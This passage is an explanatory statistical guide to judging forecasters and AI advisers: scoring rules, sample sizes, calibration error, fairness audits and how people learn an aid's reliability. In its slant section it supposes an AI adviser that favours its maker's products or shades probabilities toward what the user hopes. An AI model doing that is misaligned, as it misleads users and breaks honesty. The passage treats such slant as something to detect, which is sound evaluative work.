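A person needs fewer outcomes to detect an overconfident adviser with the log score than with the Brier score, but more to detect an overcautious one. Someone mainly worried about a chatbot that says 99% too readily needs just over half as many outcomes with the log score.

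The log score has a theoretical advantage when questions have different probabilities, as real ones do. The total difference between two advisers' log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the same running total that Wald's sequential test uses. By the Neyman-Pearson theorem, no test with the same false-alarm rate has more power to decide which of two fully specified sets of probabilities is true. Suppose half the events have a true probability of 50% and half have 2%, and one adviser is accurate while the other is ten points too high on every event. A paired test needs roughly 420 questions to tell them apart by Brier score and roughly 220 by log score. The Brier score penalizes both errors equally on average, although saying 12% instead of 2% makes an event seem six times as likely as it is, while saying 60% instead of 50% makes it seem only 1.2 times as likely.

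The theorem assumes that one adviser's probabilities are exactly right. Someone who assumes this can decide between 50% and 60% with about 151 questions in a one-sided test, or about 94 on average with Wald's method. Few people can justify the assumption, because both advisers' probabilities are usually somewhat wrong.

The log score's sensitivity to confident mistakes also has a drawback. Suppose one adviser correctly says 50% on questions where a rival says 60%. The better adviser gains an average of 0.0204 per question over the rival on the log score and 0.01 on the Brier score. Then the better adviser gives 99.9% to something that doesn't happen, while the rival gives it 90%. This one miss cancels the gains from about 226 ordinary questions on the log score and about 19 on the Brier score. If the miss is genuine, it may deserve that weight. But if someone recorded the outcome wrongly,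 or the question was ambiguous, that one question can decide the comparison under the log score.

### When the events are rare

Earthquake researchers face an extreme version of this problem. They forecast the chance of an earthquake in each of thousands of small cells, and nearly every cell has none. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, calculated how often such data would let a researcher choose between two forecasts. In their simplest case, one forecast gives each of 10,000 cells a probability of 0.001, and the other gives each cell a third of that. The researcher prefers a forecast only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the score difference favours it, and otherwise expresses no preference.

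Even with 10,000 outcomes, the scores usually favor neither forecast. When the higher forecast is true, the Brier score identifies it only 21% of the time and the log score 30%. When the lower one is true, both scores identify it 15% of the time.

The higher forecast implies only ten earthquakes and the lower one about three. A researcher needs at least 13 earthquakes to prefer the higher forecast under the Brier score and at least 12 under the log score. These thresholds differ because the break-even point is about 6.7 earthquakes for the Brier score and 6.1 for the log score. Either score favours the lower forecast only if there is no more than one earthquake. Reaching 80% power when the higher forecast is true would take roughly 40,000 cells with the log score and nearly 60,000 with the Brier score.

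The number of events limits the comparison in the same way when an AI adviser forecasts rare drug reactions or equipment failures.

The two scores also treat a forecast of zero differently when events are rare. If the true probability is 0.001, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than any forecast above 0.002, but under the log score it receives an infinite penalty if the event happens even once. Serafini and colleagues suggest that the log score may be the right choice for alarm systems, where overconfidence can put lives at risk, and that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous.

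Ordinary significance tests can fail here too. Serafini and colleagues simulated outcomes from a real five-year forecast for Italy with 8,993 cells and found that average Brier differences were not normally distributed. Intervals that assumed normality were too narrow for some pairs of forecasts and too wide for others. For the log score, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference between 88% and 96% of the time, which the researchers judged usable.

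More data doesn't correct a score that isn't proper. The earthquake study was mainly a critique of a gambling score that rewards each forecaster according to how their probability compares with everyone else's. In the 10,000-cell example, with a reference forecast five times too high, this score favors the false forecast 33% of the time and almost never favors the true one. With 20,000 cells, it favors a false forecast more than half the time.

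### What simulated tournaments show

The formulas so far compare a perfect adviser with one whose error is always the same size. In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, published by the forecasting platform Metaculus, Nikos Bosse simulated forecasters whose errors vary. Bosse drew 1,000 true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, generated an outcome for each, and repeated this 1,000 times. One forecaster always stated the true probability, and four others stated it with random noise. Bosse added the noise to the log odds because a move from 94.5% to 99.5% is a much bigger change in confidence than a move from 50% to 55%. Bosse then compared each noisy forecaster with the perfect one using a paired t-test on their log scores.

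The noisiest forecaster had an average log score of 0.581, against 0.501 for the perfect one. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the test found a significant difference less than half the time. Over 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time. A forecaster with half as much noise, whose probabilities were off by 6.5 points on average, won about 24% of the time. A calculation like the one for the Brier score suggests that it would take about 750 questions to detect this forecaster's errors with 80% power.

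Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. Each contestant's forecasts miss the true probabilities by a typical amount, up or down at random. In 87% of tournaments, a perfect contestant beats one who is typically 10 percentage points off. In 92%, a contestant who is 10 points off beats one who is 20 points off. The second contest is more lopsided because the score squares each error, which makes the expected lead per question 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, compared with 0.01 in the first.

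Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 people whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 points. The winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the very best contestants never won.

When many forecasters are compared, a less accurate one can get the best score. The best forecasters all give nearly the same probabilities and so get nearly the same score. Less accurate forecasters do worse on average, but their scores vary more, and if there are many of them, a few will have erred in the lucky direction on most questions. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster's Brier scores, where lower is better, then add up to exactly 25 over 100 questions. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected total of 26, with a standard deviation of 1, and beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. With 20 such forecasters, the chance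 that at least one beats the perfect forecaster is about 97%. That chance is still 37% after 400 questions, and falls to about 5% only after 785.

A person who tries 20 chatbots and keeps the one with the best record is in much the same position, though luck probably matters less. Aldous assumes that contestants' errors are independent, but points out that real contestants who see the same evidence tend to err in the same direction. Chatbots probably do this even more, since many of them run on the same few models. The paradox also weakens when nobody is close to perfect. With typical errors from 15 to 45 points, the better forecasters are more likely to win, though less reliably than one might expect.

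### Whether so small a difference matters

A reader of Bosse's simulation objected that if 100 questions can't separate two forecasters, perhaps the difference isn't worth knowing. Bosse replied that being consistently off by ten percentage points does matter, and that even an error that large is hard to detect with standard tests.

How much an adviser's error matters depends on the decisions the forecasts are used for. Suppose a person uses them to decide whether to insure against a loss of $100, and the price of insurance is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. An adviser who says 60% when the truth is 50% causes a mistake only when the price falls between $50 and $60, and such a mistake costs $5 on average. The error therefore costs an average of 50 cents per decision. By the time a person has seen the 785 outcomes needed to tell which adviser is better, following the worse one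 has cost them about $390.

The reader's objection is mostly right for that person, who would be foolish to spend much on finding the better adviser. The objection is wrong for an insurer that makes a million such decisions, and for anyone whose prices usually fall between $50 and $60, where the same error costs ten times as much per decision.

### Professional forecasters against AI bots

Metaculus also runs FutureEval, a tournament in which AI bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions about real events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, on a scale based on the log score. The p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time.

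A gap of 0.26 with that p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly six points on either side, so the professionals could be about six points better or worse. The spring round, with 99 shared questions, gave a more precise estimate. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* put the bots 1.25 points behind the professionals, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead.

About a hundred questions are enough when the gap is large. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots trailed by 20 points, and Metaculus established this with 96 questions (p = 0.00001). The gap has since become too small to measure with a tournament of that size. With the question-to-question variation of spring 2026, confirming a true gap of 0.26 points would take about 38,000 questions.

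A statistical tie also does not prove that the teams are equal. To show that they are within two points of each other, the whole interval for the difference between their scores has to fit between −2 and +2. With the 90% intervals that equivalence tests usually use, it would take about 700 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that two truly equal teams are this close. That is about seven tournaments the size of the spring round, and the bots would change in the meantime.

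The same caution applies to a second comparison from 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with outstanding forecasting records. *The Copier Line* reports that the institute tested whether an AI system called Cassi was more accurate than the superforecasters and got a one-sided p-value of 0.41, and that the institute noted that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially. It also reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. An adviser can therefore score well just by repeating a market price, which a person could look up themselves. The runner-up in MacKay's World Cup contest did much the same with bookmakers' odds.

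All these counts assume independent questions, and tournament questions often aren't independent. The spring round included questions on how many vehicles Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. If a tournament has ten questions about AI companies, and one team is more optimistic than the other on all ten, one good quarter for the industry can settle most of them in that team's favour. The relevant correlation is between the score differences on related questions. If the 99 spring questions came in groups of three with a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size would be only about 50. Serafini and colleagues, who work with data on earthquakes, which cluster in space and time, recommend the Diebold–Mariano test, which estimates the correlation from the sequence of score differences and widens the interval accordingly.

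## Detecting overconfidence and slanted advice

If an adviser is right only 80% of the time when it says "90%", a person can detect the overconfidence after about 69 such statements. Ranking that adviser below an accurate rival by Brier score takes far more data, 502 shared questions. But the number of statements needed to detect overconfidence rises quickly when the error appears at several confidence levels or only on certain topics.

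### One confidence level

The calculation is the one for a single adviser against a fixed standard. The standard is now the adviser's own 90%, and the person tests only for a shortfall:

n = [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1]² ≈ 69

In practice, the person counts mistakes. In 69 statements, a calibrated adviser makes about seven mistakes and the overconfident one about 14. If the person judges an adviser overconfident after 12 or more mistakes, they will wrongly flag a calibrated adviser 4% of the time and correctly flag the overconfident one 75% of the time.

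Statements at other confidence levels don't count towards the 69. If the adviser divides its answers evenly between 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the person has to look up about 345 answers to collect 69 that count. The same ten-point error takes longer to catch at lower levels. If an adviser says 70% and is right 60% of the time, the person needs about 136 of its 70% statements to catch the error.

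Overconfidence is easier to detect in real AI advisers because they repeat a few confidence values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six language models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on three standard question sets. No model used more than 28 different values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, gave a confidence of 95 on 42% of the questions and was right on 85% of those. Detecting a gap this large takes 44 answers given at 95% confidence, or about 105 answers in all.

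Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100% confidence on 68% of the questions, but was right on only 79% of those. One mistake refutes a claim of certainty, and seven such claims include at least one mistake 81% of the time. Ten answers include about seven of these claims on average, so checking about ten is usually enough to detect the overconfidence.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

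To check every confidence level at once, a person can sort answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 50% to 60% and 60% to 70%, and calculate the hit rate in each bin. A reliability diagram plots these hit rates against the average confidence in each bin. A calibrated adviser's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Adviser B in the appliance example is overconfident at both of its confidence levels, so its two points lie below the diagonal.

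Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and hit rate, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |hit rate in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Half of B's answers are off by 5 points and half by 10, which gives an ECE of 7.5 points.

Small samples inflate this number. When a perfectly calibrated adviser says 80% ten times, it gets exactly eight right only 30% of the time. Otherwise the bin shows a gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Because the formula ignores the gap's direction, bins with too many right answers don't offset bins with too few. The gap averages 9.7 percentage points with ten outcomes in the bin, 3.2 with 100, and 1 with 1,000.

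Suppose a person has 50 outcomes, ten at each of five confidence levels from 50% to 90%. A perfectly calibrated adviser's ECE will average 10.4 points, and the ECE of an adviser that is ten points overconfident at every level will average 13.9. An ECE of 12 points is therefore almost no evidence either way.

Keeping the sign of the gap between confidence and hit rate helps detect overconfidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports average confidence minus hit rate, which is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. In the example with five levels, this signed gap averages zero for the calibrated adviser and ten points for the overconfident one, and a one-sided test can tell them apart with about 124 answers in total. The test misses an adviser whose overconfidence at one level cancels its underconfidence at another.

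Even a signed gap can mislead when the sample is small. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 questions, including 50 that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On these, the stronger models gave 25% confidence, the right figure for a blind guess among four options, but were right more often than that, so the researchers call them underconfident. With only 50 questions, however, a blind guesser's score has a standard error of six percentage points. All the models also answered the same 50 questions, so if the most plausible-sounding option happened to be correct unusually often, all their scores would have risen together.

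### How many bins

Using more bins makes the inflation worse. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) derives the size of the effect for a squared version of ECE. If a calibrated adviser's probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, the squared gap averages about K/(6n), where K is the number of bins and n the number of outcomes. With 50 outcomes, the typical gap is 13 points with five bins and 18 with ten. In an extreme example from *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), nine answers go into ten bins, leaving half the bins empty and two with a single answer each. If a bin's only answer has 90% confidence, its gap is 10 points if the answer is right and 90 if it is wrong.

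A person can choose the bins so that each contains the same number of answers, which reduced the distortion in the simulations of *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020). Bins of equal width work badly for AI models because most answers land in the top one. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes formulas that subtract the part of the gap that chance would produce, and warns that tests without such a correction reject well-calibrated models too often. A person can also use a spreadsheet to draw a thousand sets of random outcomes, assuming that every stated probability is right, and see how often the simulated ECE is at least as large as the real one.

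The inflation matters most for advisers that are nearly calibrated. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured the ECE of a DeepSeek model on random subsets of a gender-bias test with 771 items. The average was 26.3 points with 50 items and 24.0 with 500. When the true error is that large, chance seldom reverses the direction of a gap, so small samples inflate the ECE only slightly. The standard deviation between subsets fell from 3.8 points with 50 items to 0.8 with 500, partly because two subsets of 500 from 771 items share most of their items.

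Too few bins cause the opposite problem. If an adviser is overconfident at 82% and underconfident at 88%, the two errors can cancel out in a bin from 80% to 90%. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but not raise it. They tested an image classifier on 25,000 pictures after correcting its confidence. Its calibration error appeared to be about 2 points with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

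### Fitting two numbers

Instead of estimating each level separately, a person can assume that an adviser's errors follow a simple pattern. The usual choice works with log odds, which for a probability q are ln(q/(1 − q)). If r is the hit rate when the adviser says q, the pattern is

ln(r/(1 − r)) = a + b × ln(q/(1 − q))

A calibrated adviser has a shift a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means that the adviser's stated probabilities are too extreme. At a slope of 0.5, events it calls 99% likely happen 91% of the time, those it calls 90% likely happen 75% of the time, and those it calls 60% likely happen 55% of the time. A shift moves every probability in the same direction. With a shift of −0.81 and a slope of 1, events it calls 90% likely happen 80% of the time, and those it calls 50% likely happen 31% of the time.

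A joint test of shift and slope uses every answer, whatever its stated confidence. Suppose an adviser says 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% equally often, with a slope of 0.63, so that its "90%" answers are right 80% of the time and its "60%" answers 56% of the time. Checking only the "90%" answers takes 276 answers in all, because only a quarter of them are at that level. Checking only the "60%" answers takes more than 1,100 answers at the 60% level. The joint test takes roughly 200 answers in all, or about 150 if the person assumes that the shift is zero and tests only for overconfidence.

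According to Kumar and colleagues, learning a correction of this kind to within an error ε takes a number of outcomes proportional to 1/ε², provided that some correction of the assumed shape is accurate. Learning a separate hit rate for each of B bins takes a number proportional to B/ε², so the difference grows with the number of bins.

The proviso matters for AI advisers because Dai and Wang suspect that the confidence level a model states most often is partly a default, given regardless of how sure the model is. If "95%" is such a default and the neighbouring values are accurate, no smooth curve fits. The two-number fit will then spread the error over all levels, making the "95%" answers look better than they are and the others worse. A sensible compromise is to fit the two numbers and also check the adviser's most common value separately.

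### What theory proves about the count

Theorists usually give only how fast the required number of outcomes grows as the tolerated error ε shrinks. If it grows on the order of 1/ε², halving the error takes four times as many outcomes, and if it grows as 1/ε³, eight times as many.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (April 2026) settles these rates for someone who wants to build a calibrated predictor. Overall calibration takes on the order of 1/ε² outcomes, because a predictor that gives the overall rate in every case is calibrated, and estimating that rate to within ε takes about that many outcomes. But such a predictor, like adviser A, has no resolution.

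Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires calibration within each of many groups. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, gives the example of a hospital's risk score. Among all patients with a score of 0.3, about 30% may have the bad outcome, even though the score is too high for older patients and too low for those from a particular clinic. When the number of groups grows as the allowed error ε shrinks, the number of outcomes needed rises to the order of 1/ε³. In the hardest cases, there are about 1/ε kinds of patient, each with its own risk, and the groups overlap so that the predictor has to get nearly all of these risks right. Each risk takes about 1/ε² outcomes to estimate, so the total is about 1/ε³. With a short, fixed list of groups, the number needed stays on the order of 1/ε², though it still rises with the number of groups.

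Those results concern the developer. For a user or regulator who wants to check a finished predictor, Okoroafor shows that on the order of (d + m)/ε² outcomes are enough, where m is the number of different probabilities the predictor states and d measures how varied the groups are. A predictor that states only a few different probabilities can therefore be checked with fewer outcomes than one that uses the whole scale. Computation can still be a problem, because for some collections of groups no fast method can even approximate the error, unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard turns out to be easy.

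Searching many groups for the largest calibration gap also inflates the measured error again. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built simulated tasks in which they knew the exact probability of every outcome, such as whether a journal would accept a paper. They measured the largest calibration gap across dozens of groups and ten bins. Even the exact probabilities, whose true error is zero, had a positive measured error at every sample size they tried.

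### Testing calibration with 50 outcomes

Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time*, studied how many outcomes it takes to tell a perfectly calibrated adviser from one whose calibration error is at least ε. They measure error by the distance to calibration, the average amount the stated probabilities would have to move to become calibrated. This measure needs no bins, and on the order of 1/ε² outcomes are both necessary and sufficient for the test. For several common measures related to expected calibration error (ECE), they prove that the test needs at least on the order of 1/ε^2.5 outcomes.

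Their simulation compared two tests on an adviser whose stated probabilities were all one point too low, which is close to perfect. With 65 outcomes, a number that a person might reach, the adviser usually passed a test using a smoothed version of ECE only at a tolerance of 10 points, the loosest they tried. Even with 2,049 outcomes, that test needed a tolerance of 3 points. The adviser usually passed a test using the distance to calibration at 3 points with 65 outcomes and at 1 point with 129. The simulation covers only how readily each test passes a good adviser, not how often it would catch a bad one.

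A scaling rate such as 1/ε² is little help on its own to someone with 50 outcomes, because it leaves out the constant. For an error of ten points, 1/ε² is 100. But catching the "90%" adviser takes 69 outcomes, and ranking an adviser who says 60% against one who correctly says 50% takes 785, although both counts follow the same scaling rate. Kipnis (2026) makes this argument for calibration tests in general in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*. In one of Kipnis's examples, doubling the strength of the signal relative to the noise cuts the sum of the two error rates from 32% to under 5%, which the scaling rate alone would not show.

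Kipnis also derives the largest number of bins a test can use for forecasts that cover a range of values, such as how many days a repair will take. This maximum is proportional to the square of the number of outcomes. In the worked example, 5,000 outcomes allow 303 bins. With 50 outcomes, the formula gives less than one bin, so no choice of bins would reveal an error of that size.

How much overconfidence a person can detect from 50 observed outcomes depends on how a chatbot's answers are spread across confidence levels. If the chatbot stated 90% confidence in all 50 answers, the person has an 80% chance of detecting overconfidence of about 12 percentage points. If the answers are split evenly over five confidence levels and the person tests the signed average gap between confidence and accuracy, the overconfidence must be about 16 points for the same chance of detection. A person who looks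 only at the ten answers given at 90% can reliably detect only a gap of nearly 40 points.

### Slant on some of the questions

Slant is often harder to catch than overconfidence because it may affect only a few questions. Suppose an adviser gives 90% confidence for every answer and is right 90% of the time on most questions. One question in ten concerns its maker's products, and on those it favours the product and is right only 80% of the time.

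An observer who knows which questions the lean affects needs 69 of them, or 690 questions in all, ten times as many as if the lean affected every answer. An observer who tracks only the average sees a hit rate of 89% instead of 90%. That difference is a tenth of the difference on the affected questions, and the count varies with the inverse square of the difference, so this observer needs roughly a hundred times as many outcomes as if the lean affected every answer, or 6,900. The exact figure is about 5,700, because an 89% adviser's results vary less than an 80% adviser's. In general, if the lean affects a share f of the questions, knowing which ones divides the count by about 1/f.

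Someone who doesn't know which topic the advice is slanted on can still do much better by testing topics separately than by watching the overall average. If they sort the questions into ten equally common topics and test each at the 0.5% level, to allow for the ten chances of a false alarm, they need about 123 outcomes per topic, or 1,230 in all. They have to choose the topics before looking at the results, because afterwards they can always find some group of questions on which the adviser did badly.

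Some kinds of slant can't be detected from the average forecast. For example, an adviser might shade its forecasts towards the user's own view, saying 60% when the user hopes for an event and 40% when the user fears one, though the true probability is 50% in both cases. If the two cases are equally common, the average forecast is right however many outcomes the user sees. A user who notes which way they are leaning before each question can measure every error in that direction and detect the slant after about 151 outcomes.

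The appliance company's adviser B is much easier to catch. It is right 96% of the time when the company's appliance is better and 64% of the time when the rival's is better, and a person needs about 24 questions of each kind to detect the difference.

### How audits for bias between groups set their sample sizes

Auditors who check whether an algorithm treats two groups of people differently face the same problem. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give this formula for the total number of people:

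n = [(1.96 + 0.842) × (σ₁ + σ₂) / (τ − t)]²

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the measure within each group, τ is the difference the auditor expects, and t is the largest difference the auditor will tolerate.

One example is a model that predicts whether Americans earn more than $50,000 a year. It predicts a high income for 44% of white people and 35% of Black people in the test data. An auditor who tolerates no difference between the groups needs 855 people to detect this one. Tolerating a difference of five percentage points would raise the number to about 4,000, because the audit would have to show that the real nine-point difference exceeds five.

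The count also depends on which measure the auditor chooses. Among people who do have high incomes, the model identifies 79% of the white group and 68% of the Black group. This 11-point difference is larger, but detecting it takes 1,379 people because those with low incomes don't count towards it. The auditor also needs to know everyone's true income, whereas comparing the predictions alone requires no outcomes. For one measure, on which the groups differ by only 0.3 points, the formula gives 846,671 people.

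These figures assume that the auditor chooses how many people to sample from each group. It is best to sample in proportion to each group's standard deviation, which here means almost equal numbers. Black people make up only 7% of the data, so an auditor who sampled at random would need about 3,200 people instead of 855.

The choice of test can matter as much as the size of the sample. *FairTree* (2026) simulated audits of 500 cases in which a model's average error was larger for a minority group. One test kept high power even when the minority made up a fifth of the cases, while another had low power whatever the minority's share. Someone who already knew which two groups to compare, and compared them directly, would have detected a difference of that size about 99% of the time.

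A group can also be too small for any difference to be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a group's results must be, at each group size, to count as evidence of bias. Under a simple binomial test, if a lender's algorithm rejects half of all applicants, four rejections out of four are not significant at the 5% level, because that would happen by chance 6% of the time, but five out of five are. If the algorithm rejects 80% of all applicants, a group needs at least 14 members before rejecting all of them counts as evidence.

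## How people update their estimate after each outcome

Someone who checks an AI adviser's answers one at a time has a rough impression of how often the adviser is right, rarely an exact tally, and adjusts it after each outcome. What they learn from 83 outcomes therefore depends on how large the adjustments are and how long earlier outcomes keep their influence. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) compares several rules that people might follow, some of which use only a small part of the evidence.

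### The rules on the same ten outcomes

Suppose a person expects an adviser to be right 75% of the time. They then see two right answers, one wrong, five right and two wrong, which makes seven right out of ten.

Bayesian counting is the beta-prior calculation described earlier. Here the person's initial expectation counts as much as having seen three right answers and one wrong one. The order of the outcomes doesn't affect the estimate.

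The delta rule shifts the estimate by a fixed fraction of the gap between expectation and outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, the delta rule raises an estimate of 75% to 77.5% after a right answer and lowers it to 67.5% after a wrong one. Counting follows the same formula, but its learning rate shrinks, in this example from 1/5 for the first outcome to 1/14 for the tenth, so the two rules give similar estimates at first. By the hundredth outcome, counting moves the estimate only about 1% of the way toward the new outcome, while the delta rule still moves it 10%.

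The two-speed delta rule, which Strickland and colleagues call "two-kernel", keeps a slow estimate and a fast one. The person reports the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that the adviser has changed. The table uses a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.35 and a threshold of 30 points, the average values for one group in the study.

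| Outcome | Counting | Delta rule, α = 0.1 | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Two-speed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 right | 80% | 78% | 76% | 84% | 76% |
| 2 right | 83% | 80% | 76% | 89% | 76% |
| 3 wrong | 71% | 72% | 74% | 58% | 74% |
| 4 right | 75% | 75% | 75% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 right | 78% | 77% | 76% | 82% | 76% |
| 6 right | 80% | 79% | 76% | 89% | 76% |
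| 7 right | 82% | 81% | 77% | 93% | 77% |
| 8 right | 83% | 83% | 78% | 95% | 78% |
| 9 wrong | 77% | 75% | 75% | 62% | 75% |
| 10 wrong | 71% | 68% | 73% | 40% | 40% |

The two-speed estimate hardly moves for nine outcomes and then falls by 35 points. One more right answer would bring it back to 74%.

In memory sampling, people estimate reliability by recalling past outcomes instead of keeping a running estimate. In one version, the person recalls a single outcome, with recent outcomes more likely to come to mind, or uses their original expectation. If the chances of recall match the delta rule's weights with α = 0.1, then after the tenth outcome the person's estimate is 100% with probability 41%, 75% with probability 35% and 0% with probability 24%. The average is the delta rule's 68%, but individual judgements vary between these three values. In another version, the person bases the estimate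 on either the latest outcome or the average of all outcomes so far.

In a third version, contingent sampling, the person looks for earlier moments that resemble the present one and bases their estimate on what happened next. Suppose they treat moments as similar when the latest outcome was the same. After the ninth answer, which was wrong, their estimate rises from 83% to 100%, because the only earlier mistake was followed by a right answer. After the tenth, which was also wrong, it falls to 50%, because one of the two earlier mistakes was followed by a right answer and the other by a wrong one.

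The psychologist Charles Gallistel and colleagues proposed a different kind of rule in 2014, based on the principle "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". The person keeps an estimate until the evidence against it passes a threshold. They then ask whether the adviser has changed, and if they decide it has, they use only the outcomes since the change. With an ordinary 5% test as the threshold, the estimate stays at 75% through all ten outcomes. Four more wrong answers in a row would be needed to pass the threshold. If the person then decided the adviser had changed after the eighth answer, the estimate would drop to 30% at once.

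### Three experiments with a ship-classification aid

Strickland and colleagues fitted these rules to data from three earlier experiments. Experiment 1 came from *The Perception of Automation Reliability and Acceptance of Automated Advice* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2023), and the other two came from *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022). In all three, students classified ships on a map with help from an automated aid. The researchers excluded 20 students who seemed not to be making real judgements, which left 240.

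For each ship, a participant chose one of six types and stated their confidence. They then saw the aid's recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and learned the right answer. They then used a slider to rate how likely they thought the aid's next classification was to be correct. Each participant made 120 of these judgements in Experiment 1 and 160 in Experiments 2 and 3. Nobody warned them that the aid's accuracy might change. At the start of Experiment 3, they were told that the aid had been right 90% of the time in the past.

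The table gives the aid's hit rate in successive blocks of 40 ships, along with the average fitted values for the two-speed rule.

| Experiment and condition | Aid's hit rate | Slow rate | Fast rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high | 90%, 75%, 75% | 0.03 | 0.35 | 31 points |
| 1, low | 60%, 75%, 75% | 0.03 | 0.38 | 35 points |
| 2, start high | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55% | 0.03 | 0.35 | 30 points |
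| 2, start low | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95% | 0.01 | 0.44 | 34 points |
| 2, constant | 75% throughout | 0.01 | 0.44 | 31 points |
| 3, large drop | 90%, 30%, 90%, 90% | 0.04 | 0.31 | 29 points |
| 3, medium drop | 90%, 50%, 90%, 90% | 0.02 | 0.11 | 15 points |
| 3, small drop | 90%, 70%, 90%, 90% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 33 points |

The researchers scored each rule on how well it fitted each participant's judgements, with a penalty for extra adjustable numbers, and added up the scores within each condition. The two-speed rule had the best total in seven of the eight conditions. A version of memory sampling had the best total in the start-low condition, but without one participant who gave unusual answers, the two-speed rule was best there too.

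The winning model fitted best because the latest outcome affected people's judgements more than earlier ones did (a strong recency effect), but the aid's longer record also had some influence. An ordinary delta rule gave the latest outcome too little influence when its learning rate was low, and fitted the slower learning badly when the rate was high. Contingent sampling failed because it predicted that participants would lower their estimate after a right answer, but they raised it. It made this prediction because it relies on matching past sequences, and each batch of ships had a preset number of right answers, which made a right answer slightly less likely just after another one.

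The group result hides large differences between people. For 83% of participants, one rule fitted clearly better than the others. The table shows how these participants were divided among the rules.

| Best-fitting rule | Range over the eight conditions | Simple average |
|---|---|---|
| Two-speed delta rule | 17% to 48% | 31% |
| No learning | 4% to 47% | 21% |
| Memory sampling, the two recency versions | 0% to 43% | 17% |
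| "If it ain't broke" | 4% to 37% | 15% |
| Ordinary delta rule | 5% to 22% | 13% |
| Bayesian counting | 0% to 9% | 2% |
| Contingent sampling | 0% to 4% | under 1% |

(The paper's text puts the bottom of the no-learning range at 7%, but its breakdown by condition includes a 4%.)

Even when the aid was right 75% of the time throughout, counting best fit only 4% of the clearly classified participants. Participants couldn't have known that the rate was constant, so not counting wasn't necessarily a mistake. The 47% who showed no learning were in the small-drop condition. They had heard that the aid was right 90% of the time, and for three quarters of the session it was, so ignoring the outcomes did them little harm.

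The slider returned to 50% before every judgement, which may have pulled answers towards the middle. Strickland and colleagues repeated the analysis, allowing for distorted probability judgements, and the two-speed rule still did best.

### What a constant learning rate costs

The delta rule gives the latest outcome a weight of α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on. Once the starting impression has faded, these weights add up to 1 and their squares add up to α/(2 − α). In a plain average of n outcomes, the squared weights add up to 1/n. The delta rule's estimate is therefore only as precise as a plain average of

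n = (2 − α)/α

outcomes. With α = 0.1, the effective sample size never exceeds 19, even if the person watches a thousand answers.

Suppose this person has to decide whether an adviser is right 80% or 90% of the time, with both equally likely beforehand. Their estimate has a standard deviation of about 9 points for an 80% adviser and about 7 points for a 90% adviser, so the estimates for the two advisers overlap heavily. Even with the best cutoff, this person chooses correctly only about three times in four. Someone who counts all the outcomes chooses correctly about 90% of the time after 83 outcomes and 98% after 200.

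| Learning rate | Largest effective sample size | Chance of telling 80% from 90% | Outcomes to move halfway after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 199 | 98% | 69 |
| 0.03 | 66 | 88% | 23 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 73% | 7 |
| 0.35 | 5 | just over 60% | 2 |

To match a plain average of n outcomes, a person needs a learning rate of 2/(n + 1) or less. The limit is 0.024 for the 83 outcomes needed to tell an adviser that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time, and 0.005 for the 368 needed to tell 80% from 85%.

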